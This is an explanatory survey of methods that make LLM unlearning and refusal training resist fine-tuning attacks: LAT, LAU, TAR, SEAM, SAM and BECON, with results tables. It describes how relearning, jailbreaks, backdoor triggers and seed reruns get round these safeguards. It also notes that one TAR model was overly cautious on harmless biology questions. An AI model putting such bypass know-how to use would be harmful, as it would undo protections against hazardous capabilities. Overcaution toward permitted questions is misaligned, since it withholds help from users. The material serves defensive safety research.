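The original model scored 62.5% in biology and 43.2% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, RMU and RMU-LAT each regained 6.6 points after the attack. RMU-LAT finished lower only because it started lower, and it recovered a smaller share of its loss because it had lost more. In biology, GA-LAT regained more points than GA but still finished below it, also because it started lower.

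The final scores do matter to anyone deciding whether to release a model, and they favour LAT in all four comparisons. In biology, RMU scored 50.3% after the attack and RMU-LAT 43.0%, while in cybersecurity GA scored 42.2% and GA-LAT 40.0%. But each figure is an average over only three random seeds, and the scores varied a lot. The standard error of RMU's biology score is 5.8 points and that of RMU-LAT's is 7.4, which gives the difference between them a standard error of

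$$\sqrt{5.8^2 + 7.4^2} \approx 9.4 \text{ points.}$$

The difference is 7.3 points, so this comparison alone provides almost no evidence. The other three differences are between 1.5 and 1.9 times their standard errors. It would be surprising for all four to favour LAT by chance, though they probably aren't independent, since the same training runs may have supplied the scores for both subjects.

A stronger RMU could also produce a lower starting point. Strengthening RMU lowers both WMDP scores and general ability, as adding LAT did. With LAT, RMU scored 1.2 points lower on MMLU and 2.1 points lower on AGIEval, a benchmark built from human exams. The AGIEval drop, from 35.8% to 33.7%, is more than three times its standard error, which makes it better established than any of the gains after relearning. A fair test would compare RMU-LAT with a stronger RMU that had lost the same amount of general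 ability. Sheshadri and colleagues kept RMU's strength fixed, so they can't rule out that the stronger RMU would have done just as well.

LAT looks better with gradient ascent (GA). GA-LAT forgot more than GA and also scored higher on AGIEval, at 32.1% against 30.2%. Stronger unlearning wouldn't normally improve general ability, so LAT did more than strengthen the unlearning. However, gradient ascent is a poor starting point. Even with LAT, it left the model with less general ability than RMU-LAT did, and two passages were enough to bring GA-LAT's biology score back to 55.4%.

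### Latent Adversarial Unlearning

A second group arrived at much the same idea within a few weeks. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, call their version Latent Adversarial Unlearning (LAU). If $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss on the forget set, their objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

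The inner search again finds the disturbance, within a bound $\kappa$, that best restores the forgotten answer $y$. The outer training updates the model so that even this disturbance fails to restore $y$.

They applied it to two existing methods. *AdvGA* uses the objective as it stands, which amounts to gradient ascent under attack. *AdvNPO* is built on negative preference optimisation (NPO), which compares the model's loss on the forget set with the original model's and eases off as the two move apart. With $L_\delta$ for the lowest loss the attack can reach and $L_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model's loss, AdvNPO minimises

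$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_\delta}{L_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original.

Yuan and colleagues tested both on RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget everything about a famous person, such as Stephen King, but keep closely related facts. They scored each response by how much of the correct answer it contained. In these results for Llama-3-8B, "retain loss" means that the method also trained the model on text it should retain.

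| Method | Facts to forget | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| GA | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 46.3 | 76.5 |
| AdvNPO with retain loss | 21.4 | 70.5 |

AdvNPO made models forget far more than NPO did. It also damaged their knowledge of neighbouring facts, noticeably but to a smaller degree. General ability barely changed in most of the models, as Yuan and colleagues report, but there were exceptions. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGA without a retain loss cut the score on neighbouring facts from 72.0 to 24.3 and the score on a test of factual knowledge from 61.2 to 28.8.

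They also varied the attack. Disturbing early layers worked best, and the benefit disappeared in deep layers, where a disturbance has less influence on the output. More search steps improved forgetting at first, then made it worse. Even a small random disturbance, without any search, made the model forget more than the ordinary method did. So some of the benefit may come from training under noise of any kind, which would take much less computation than searching for the worst case. Sheshadri and colleagues did not include random noise as a comparison.

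To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues searched for strings of odd characters that would bring the forgotten facts back when added to a question. These strings raised scores nearly twice as much in models trained without LAU as in models trained with it. The team did not retrain any of the models, so the results don't show whether LAU resists relearning.

### Later tests with stronger retraining

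Che and colleagues included RMU-LAT in their comparison of unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. They gave RMU and RMU-LAT the same strength, layers and learning rate, and attacked both with a wider range of retraining than training on two repeated passages. The table again shows the best saved version for each method.

| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Gap closed | MMLU |
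|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| RMU-LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 60% |

The original model scored 70%. This time RMU-LAT did worse than RMU, with higher scores both before and after the attacks. Tampering raised RMU-LAT's score by 32 points and RMU's by 31, so LAT again made almost no difference to how much the attacks recovered. RMU-LAT's slightly higher MMLU score suggests that this version had unlearned less.

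LAT is hard to tune, and these settings may not have suited it. But three of its original developers, Ewart, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, also worked on this comparison, so inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain the result. Che and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores.

LAT has not done much better with other methods. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that adding it to NPO on the same Llama model raised the average robustness score by only 0.03. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) added it to representation rerouting, which turns hazardous activations perpendicular to their original direction. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter model, disturbed six layers at once and gave the attack four search steps per update. Overall, rerouting performed about equally well with and without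 LAT, though LAT helped against some prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on unrelated text from Wikitext undid the unlearning in both versions.

### Why the protection may not reach the weights

There is a reason to expect some protection against retraining. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and that fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$. The layer's output becomes

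$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a + \Delta W\,a.$$

For that one input, the effect is the same as adding the disturbance $\delta = \Delta W\,a$ to the original output. So a model that tolerates every disturbance up to a certain size also tolerates any change to this layer that disturbs its output by no more than that size.

A relearning attack need not stay within that size, however. In the two-dimensional example, LAT lowered the constant to $-17$ so that no disturbance of length 1 could make the word likely. Someone who can change the weights can instead raise the constant by 10, which brings the word back to 50% at the ordinary activation $(1, 1)$. The developer could train with a larger bound, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that RMU fails to unlearn when the attack used in training is too strong.

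Fine-tuning can also change every layer at once, and small changes can add up across the network. LAT disturbs the activations at one or a few layers and keeps the weights fixed during the attack. With RMU, the mechanism that scrambles the activations therefore stays intact throughout the attack. Fine-tuning can dismantle that mechanism or train the later layers to decode its output.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, point to a mismatch of this kind to explain why RMU remained relatively weak even after they had hardened it by another method. RMU trains only layers 5 to 7, while a relearning attack can alter the whole model. The mismatch also applies to RMU-LAT, which trains the same three layers. Adding LAT does not enable the training to remove the facts stored in higher layers.

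Che and colleagues' results fit this account. When they compared which of their 65 models each attack succeeded on, the main pattern separated fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks, including disturbing activations. Disturbing activations tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks. A model's resistance to disturbed activations therefore predicts its resistance to prompt attacks better than it predicts its resistance to retraining.

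LAT has its clearest successes against unknown inputs to a model whose weights stay fixed. Sheshadri and colleagues used it on models with a *backdoor*, a secret phrase that makes a model answer harmfully. In one case, ordinary training on safer answers raised the model's safety rating with the phrase present from $-10.1$ to $-4.3$, and adding LAT raised it to 2.5, although the training never used the phrase. LAT also reduced the familiarity with Harry Potter that a model showed when its prompt included a summary of the books, from 0.116 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's MMLU score fell by 1.7 points.

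The obvious defence against retraining is to let the simulated attack change the weights. Fan and colleagues do this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against a small worst-case change to the weights instead of a disturbance of the activations. TAR goes further and simulates the fine-tuning itself. O'Brien and colleagues consider rerouting with LAT algorithmically similar to TAR, the main difference being what the simulated attacker can adjust.

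## Training against simulated fine-tuning: TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates relearning attacks during training. It copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR for developers who want to publish a model's weights.

TAR borrows from meta-learning, in which researchers look for weights from which a model can learn a new task with little further training. Tamirisa and colleagues instead look for weights that keep a model poor at hazardous tasks even after it is trained on hazardous text. Their method has two phases, and most of their experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

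### Phase one: an initial safeguard

The first phase is ordinary unlearning, with a method called Random Mapping. Like RMU, it scrambles the activations on hazardous text. RMU sends them all toward one vector, while Random Mapping assigns each token in the vocabulary its own random vector, $r(x)$, and turns the activations $h(x)$ at every layer to point the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big[1 - \cos\big(h(x),\, r(x)\big)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(D_{\text{retain}})$$

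The second term is the usual next-token prediction loss on text covering knowledge the model should keep. If the first term reached zero, the direction of an activation would depend only on the token at that position, not on the words around it.

Random Mapping alone lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 61.6% on average, which made the method about as fragile as other unlearning methods. The second phase is meant to make the unlearning resist fine-tuning.

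### Phase two: attack a copy, then update the original

The second phase consists of 750 rounds. In each one, the program:

1. copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would;
2. measures at intervals how well the copy meets the defender's goal on other hazardous text, and computes which change to the copy's weights would improve the result;
3. runs retain-set text through the original model and computes which change would best preserve its abilities;
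4. throws the copy away and applies both changes to the original weights.

Written as one objective, this is

$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The tamper-resistance loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, is low when the attacked copy is still safe. The two weights $\lambda$ set the balance between robustness and general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues used $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$ for biology and cybersecurity and $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 3$ for chemistry, with $\lambda_{\text{retain}} = 1$ for all three.

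For each subject, the program chooses among six simulated attacks, which differ in their text and learning rate. A single 64-step run also includes shorter attacks. For example, the copy after four steps is the result of a four-step attack. If the program measures the copy every fourth step, it gets 16 attacks without training for more than 64 steps.

The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

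The first is the prediction loss again. The second keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of a frozen reference copy, much as RMU's retain loss does. The retain set combined harmless biology text with instructions and answers, so that the model could still converse.

TAR therefore takes a lot of computation. Its 750 rounds contain 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, whereas RMU needs a few hundred updates in total. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but still had to move part of the defender's training state into the computers' ordinary memory during each attack. They list the computation needed to scale to larger models as a limitation. Shortening the simulated attacks would save computation but weaken the defence. When they compared attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the models trained against longer attacks resisted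 fine-tuning for longer.

### The first-order shortcut

The program needs to know how to change the original weights, but it measures the damage on the attacked copy. Strictly, it should work out how each change to the starting point would alter the end of the attack. For an attack of a single step of size $\eta$ on the attacker's loss $A$, the attacked weights are $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla A(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

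$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = (I - \eta H)\, \nabla_{\theta'}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta').$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $A$, with one entry for every pair of weights. A model with eight billion weights would need about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The Hessian's effect can be computed without writing the table out, but following that effect back through 64 steps would still take far too much memory.

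TAR treats everything the attack added to the weights as a constant, so the bracket becomes the identity matrix $I$ and can be dropped. The program then computes the best change for the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

The accuracy of this shortcut depends on the attack. Suppose a model has one weight, and each attack step moves it a tenth of the way toward 4, the attacker's ideal value. One step takes the weight from 0 to 0.4, or from 1 to 1.3. Moving the start by 1 therefore moves the end by 0.9, close to the 1 that the shortcut assumes. After 64 steps, however, both runs end within 0.005 of 4, so moving the start by 1 has almost no effect on the end, though the shortcut still assumes a difference of 1.

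A language model is far more complicated than this, and attacks from different starting points may not lead to the same place. The finished model resisted attacks that were much longer than the simulated ones, which is the evidence that the shortcut is good enough. But a change that would have helped the copy is not guaranteed to help the original withstand the next attack.

### Why maximising entropy worked better

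The obvious choice for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. An attacker who fine-tunes on biology papers tries to lower the *cross-entropy*, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The defender would train the original model so that the cross-entropy stays high after the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with maximising the attacker's cross-entropy loss. The loss has no upper limit, so training can diverge. Even when they capped it, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps but stay low in later ones, so an attacker who kept fine-tuning would have recovered the removed knowledge quickly.

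They had much more success with *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens. The difference shows up in a vocabulary of four tokens where the first is correct:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The first prediction puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token. Its cross-entropy is therefore high, which looks like a success for the defender, but its entropy is close to zero. To raise the entropy, training has to spread the probability evenly across all tokens.

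With entropy as the goal, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss curve at a high level, whereas the older goal only raised its starting point. They don't explain why entropy has this effect. One possibility is that a model can make the right token unlikely while still storing all its information about the text, which a few training steps can then expose.

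An older method, MLAC, gives some idea of how much the choice of loss matters. It also trains against simulated fine-tuning but reverses the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted it to Llama-3-8B and capped the loss to stop it from diverging. After attacks, the MLAC model's biology score averaged 50.6%, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and its general ability was also worse.

Training a model to have high entropy on hazardous text is not enough without the simulated attacks. A model trained only for high entropy scored 33.2% in biology before real attacks and 65.8% after them.

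### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues tested each defence with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in chemistry and cybersecurity. Most ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated attacks. They ran each attack with three random seeds and averaged the results. The MMLU figures leave out subjects related to the one the model was meant to forget. LLMU is the older method that makes a model less likely to produce hazardous text.

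| Subject | Method | MMLU | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | – |
| Biology | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |
| Chemistry | No defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% | – |
| Chemistry | LLMU | 67.0% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 80% |
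| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 91% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | −7% |
| Cybersecurity | No defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% | – |
| Cybersecurity | LLMU | 66.1% | 27.6% | 41.3% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 75% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 22% |

The attacks undid most of the unlearning from RMU and LLMU but little of TAR's. TAR also reduced general ability far more than the other two methods, lowering MMLU by an average of 10.6 points over the three subjects. Lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 in biology kept MMLU at 62.5% but weakened resistance to the attacks, giving a post-attack score of 39.9%. MMLU may understate the loss, since the TAR model in Che and colleagues' comparison could barely hold a conversation.

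When Tamirisa and colleagues left out one phase at a time, they found that the phases do different jobs.

| Version | MMLU | WMDP biology before attack | After attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Phase two only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both phases | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Phase one makes the model fail WMDP before an attack, and phase two accounts for nearly all of the robustness. In the middle row of the table, which omits the initial safeguard, the model still answered almost half of the biology questions correctly before the attacks, which were meant to raise that score but lowered it by 12 points. Since the model still had the knowledge, TAR can't have protected it by erasing it, and it is more likely that the attacks damaged the model.

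Other results support this. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the general score was low too. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is then the attacker's problem. During one biology attack, the model's loss on the text stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, so it typically gave the right next token a probability of less than one in a thousand. A model that lacked only biology knowledge would do far better, because much of any biology paper consists of ordinary words such as "the" and "of".

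An honest user could run into the same damage. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a TAR model may perform poorly if it is fine-tuned on data that contains hazardous text. Fine-tuning on clean data worked. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, and raised its WMDP score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### The refusal experiment

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR, for only 100 rounds, to make refusals harder to remove. The simulated attacker trained the model to give harmful answers, and the defender's loss was lower when the attacked copy still assigned a higher probability to a refusal than to the harmful answer. They ran five real fine-tuning attacks using a dataset of 541 conversations in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests, and measured how often standard jailbreak prompts succeeded afterward.

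| Model | MT-Bench | Jailbreak success before attack | After attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| With rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| With TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR reduced jailbreak success after fine-tuning by 8.6 points. It also made the model worse at conversation and more than doubled jailbreak success before any tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues say that the score before an attack was not a priority, and they suggest combining TAR with a strong initial safeguard such as rerouting. A developer using TAR as it stands would gain a little protection against people who can fine-tune the model but lose some against everyone who can prompt it.

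### Where the defence gives way

TAR protects best against attacks that resemble the simulated ones. Tamirisa and colleagues report that its robustness varied under parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed, and at some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered.

They argue that developers can patch such gaps. An early version failed against an attack that combined harmless and hazardous text, which restored biology accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a short attack of this type to the simulated attacks reduced that accuracy to 29.7% and lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which attack to expect, but it also means that much of the robustness depends on anticipating the right attacks, and nobody can add a new one to the training after publishing the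 weights. Casper and colleagues raise the same concern about adversarial methods in general because they train against only a narrow class of attacks. They suggest that a more varied set might protect more broadly.

The average can also hide complete failures of the defense. If 24 attacks left a model at 32% and two restored it fully to 70.5%, the average would be 35%, almost exactly what TAR scored in biology.

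Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the biology model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, focusing on the worst case. They first repeated three of the original attacks, using the original code and five random seeds for each. The published scores fell within the range they found. But for all three attacks, the most successful of the five runs brought WMDP accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model, so an attacker could have broken the defence by rerunning an attack with different seeds.

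Fine-tuning on the retain set also brought back most of the accuracy, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, as with RMU.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks failed. In those runs, the model's loss rose sharply within the first few steps because the first weight updates were extremely large. The researchers suspect that these updates broke the model. In runs without this early instability, the loss fell smoothly and most of the hazardous knowledge returned every time. This fits the signs of damage in Tamirisa and colleagues' own results. It also makes the protection look fragile, because a defence that works by destabilising training will fail against anyone who can prevent the instability.

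They also found problems before any attack. The first TAR model they tested scored about 25% on WMDP biology by the standard method, which counts only the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o grade its full answers, it got more than 45% right. A second version didn't have this weakness, but it was overly cautious about harmless biology questions. It also did worse than the original Llama on a wider range of tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

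RepNoise, which turns activations on harmful text into noise, did no better in their tests. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour. The original test of RepNoise was also flawed, because about three-quarters of its questions appeared in the data used for training and attacks.

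Tamirisa and colleagues answered some of these criticisms in a later version of their paper. They found that the first model was vulnerable to chat formatting because their retain set had mistakenly included a good deal of hazardous material. The vulnerability disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the model. They also found that a bug in a standard software library had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had presented the text only in orders already used in TAR's training.

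After fixing the bug, Tamirisa and colleagues agreed that robustness varies from run to run when attacks last 1,000 steps, the length Qi and colleagues used. They maintain that it is consistent up to 500 steps. The results in the table above come from the corrected tests. According to Qi and colleagues, the original paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims resistance to only hundreds. In their note on the criticism, Tamirisa and colleagues don't discuss the recovery from harmless text.

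Casper and colleagues reach a similar figure for the whole field. Based on tests by outside researchers, they estimate that state-of-the-art methods withstand several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They say that models trained with these methods tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

### SEAM: making the attack destroy the model

If TAR works partly by letting attacks wreck the model, a developer could aim for that outcome directly. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) does this with a method called SEAM. SEAM is meant to produce a model that works normally and can be fine-tuned on ordinary data, but stops working when someone trains it on harmful answers.

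Their method relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

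At its minimum of $-1$, the gradients point in opposite directions, and any step that helps with harmful answers hurts everything else.

Suppose a model has two weights, $g_a = (3, 4)$, and the attacker takes a step of size 0.1. The weights move by $(-0.3, -0.4)$, which lowers the harmful loss by about 2.5. The harmless loss changes by roughly the dot product of $g_b$ with this movement. If $g_b$ is $(4, -3)$, at right angles to $g_a$, the change is $-1.2 + 1.2 = 0$, so the attacker lowers the harmful loss without raising the harmless loss. If $g_b$ is $(-3, -4)$, the harmless loss rises by $0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5$, as much as the harmful loss falls.

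The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths, so it doesn't ensure that one step does much damage. SEAM therefore adds an unlearning loss that pushes the model further from harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more steps in the damaging direction. A third loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues left out this loss, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack.

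Minimising the cosine raises the same difficulty with second derivatives as TAR does. Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights:

$$H v \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $v$ is the direction of interest and $\epsilon$ is a small number, 0.001 in the SEAM experiments. Much larger or smaller values made the estimate too inaccurate to be useful. The extra gradients roughly tripled SEAM's training time, which was within the range of the other defences tested.

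The experiments on Llama-2-7B measured harmfulness with a classifier and general ability as the average score on four benchmarks, including MMLU. The attacks differed in learning rate.

| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | General ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| Weakest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
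| Medium | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| Strongest | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The weaker of these attacks failed to make the SEAM model harmful, and the strong ones left it producing strings of disconnected words. Further training on 10,000 examples did little to restore a destroyed model. Without the cosine term, attacks no longer harmed general ability, so the self-destruction comes from the opposed gradients.

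Honest users seem fairly unlikely to set off the trap by accident. The SEAM model learned ordinary tasks about as well as the original. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, its general ability held at 50.8% and its harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

SEAM did less well on newer models. Before any attack, it lowered the general ability of Llama-3-8B from 61.5% to 55.2%, a much larger loss than on Llama-2. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if it scores above 10% for harmfulness while still scoring above 30% for general ability. No attack in their main set compromised Llama-2, but a weak attack using kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on left it at 11.7% for harmfulness and 49.7% for general ability. Another attack brought Llama-3-8B to 12.6% and 35.5%, and a third brought a related three-billion-parameter model to 17.5%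 and 40.4%. All three models count as compromised by this definition, although the same attacks made the undefended versions much more harmful, at 27.1%, 78.0% and 77.4%.

These experiments also measured willingness to give harmful answers, so they don't show whether SEAM would stop WMDP knowledge from returning. Wang and colleagues did not test very large models, and they call for more work on attacks that pursue a harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that both TAR and SEAM can be bypassed without fine-tuning, though TAR held up better.

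## Why the knowledge returns, and the defence each explanation suggests

Developers can train a model against simulated attacks without knowing why relearning is so fast. An explanation might lead to a defence that needs less compute, because they could correct the weakness directly instead of simulating thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

Several groups have proposed explanations for why the knowledge returns, and most have built a method based on their explanation. Relearning moves the unlearned model's weights back to values that give the right answers. How long this takes depends on how far the weights have to move and how strongly training on the attacker's text pushes them in the right direction.

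### Steep slopes and flat regions

Fan and colleagues attribute relearning to the shape of the loss around the unlearned model. They mainly studied negative preference optimisation (NPO). After NPO, the model's loss on hazardous text was high, as intended, but it was at a narrow peak, so small changes to the weights changed it sharply. On text covering knowledge the model should keep, the loss looked much the same before and after unlearning.

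To flatten the peak they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. For unlearning, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, and $\delta$ is a change to the weights with norm at most $\rho$. As in LAT, the inner problem finds the worst change and the outer problem trains the model to withstand it.

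SAM needs no simulated fine-tuning run. Over a very short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, so the worst change simply follows the gradient:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2}.$$

If the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and $\rho = 0.01$, then $\delta^* = (0.006, 0.008)$. SAM shifts the weights by $\delta^*$, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This requires one extra gradient computation per update, whereas TAR simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning. The forget loss at the shifted weights is approximately $\ell_f + \rho\|\nabla \ell_f\|$, so SAM in effect penalises the steepness of the forget loss.

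Fan and colleagues unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned it on a few passages from the forget set. They averaged the results over five random selections of passages. The original model scores about 64% on the biology questions and 58% on MMLU.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology before attack | After 20 passages | After 60 passages | After 20 passages, three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
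| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM clearly slowed relearning after NPO and gradient difference, though relearning from 60 passages still closed about three-quarters of the gap for NPO with SAM. SAM had little effect on MMLU, but the two methods it helped most had already lowered MMLU by 14 or 15 points. With RMU, which lowers MMLU by about one point, SAM reduced the final score after relearning by only three to five points.

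In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, setting $\rho$ to 0.001 gave little protection, and setting it to 0.1 cut the model's score from 34.7 to 23.9 on knowledge it should have kept.

Smoothing methods that take less compute than SAM gave some of the same protection against relearning. Averaging the weights from several late points in training kept NPO's biology score to 31% after the attacker trained on 20 passages, almost as low as with SAM, and the MMLU score was 46%. Adding random noise to the weights kept the biology score to 35%. SAM's advantage was larger when the attacker trained on the passages several times.

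Flatness did much less against a longer attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* includes an outside test of SAM on Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others. The attacker trained on four-fifths of the facts for 100 epochs. Cybersecurity accuracy returned to 57.1% after NPO and to 57.7% after NPO with SAM, against 57.6% in the original model. In biology, adding SAM lowered the final accuracy from 66.7% to 61.9%, but the original model had scored only 64.0%. With NPO, SAM seems to delay relearning without removing much knowledge.

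Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, look at the slope from the attacker's side. Earlier work had tried to slow harmful fine-tuning by making the attacker's loss curve far more in some directions than in others. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa$. For a bowl-shaped loss, a classical result says that after $t$ steps the squared distance to the best weights is at most

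$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t$$

times its starting value. With $\kappa = 1000$ and 100 steps, that is 90%, which sounds like very slow progress. But it is only an upper limit. Knowing that a journey takes at most ten hours doesn't rule out arriving in one.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived upper limits on how fast the attacker could reduce the loss. A step of size $\eta$ lowers a bowl-shaped loss by at most $\eta\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the gradient has length 2, the loss can fall by at most 0.04. If the developer shrinks the gradient's length to 0.2, the loss can fall by at most 0.0004. So the released weights should be where the attacker's loss is high and nearly flat.

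Their method, BECON, measures how much one short step would help the attacker, and trains the model to make this small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attacker}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{attacker}}\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{attacker}}}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{attacker}}\|}\right) \approx \rho\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{attacker}}\|.$$

It gives most weight to the examples that the step would help most, and adds two further terms to raise the condition number.

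The approximation on the right is nearly SAM's penalty, except that SAM applies it to the forget loss. With NPO, the forget loss levels off as the model moves away from the original, even where the attacker's loss is still steep, so a method that flattens the attacker's loss directly may work better.

The results are at least consistent with that. After Zephyr-7B was fine-tuned on 60 biology passages, its score returned to 63% with NPO alone and reached 36% with NPO and BECON. When the attacker instead went through the passages three times, the score reached 51% with NPO alone and stayed at its starting 26% with BECON added. In a separate set of experiments, the score rose to 55% with SAM after 60 passages.

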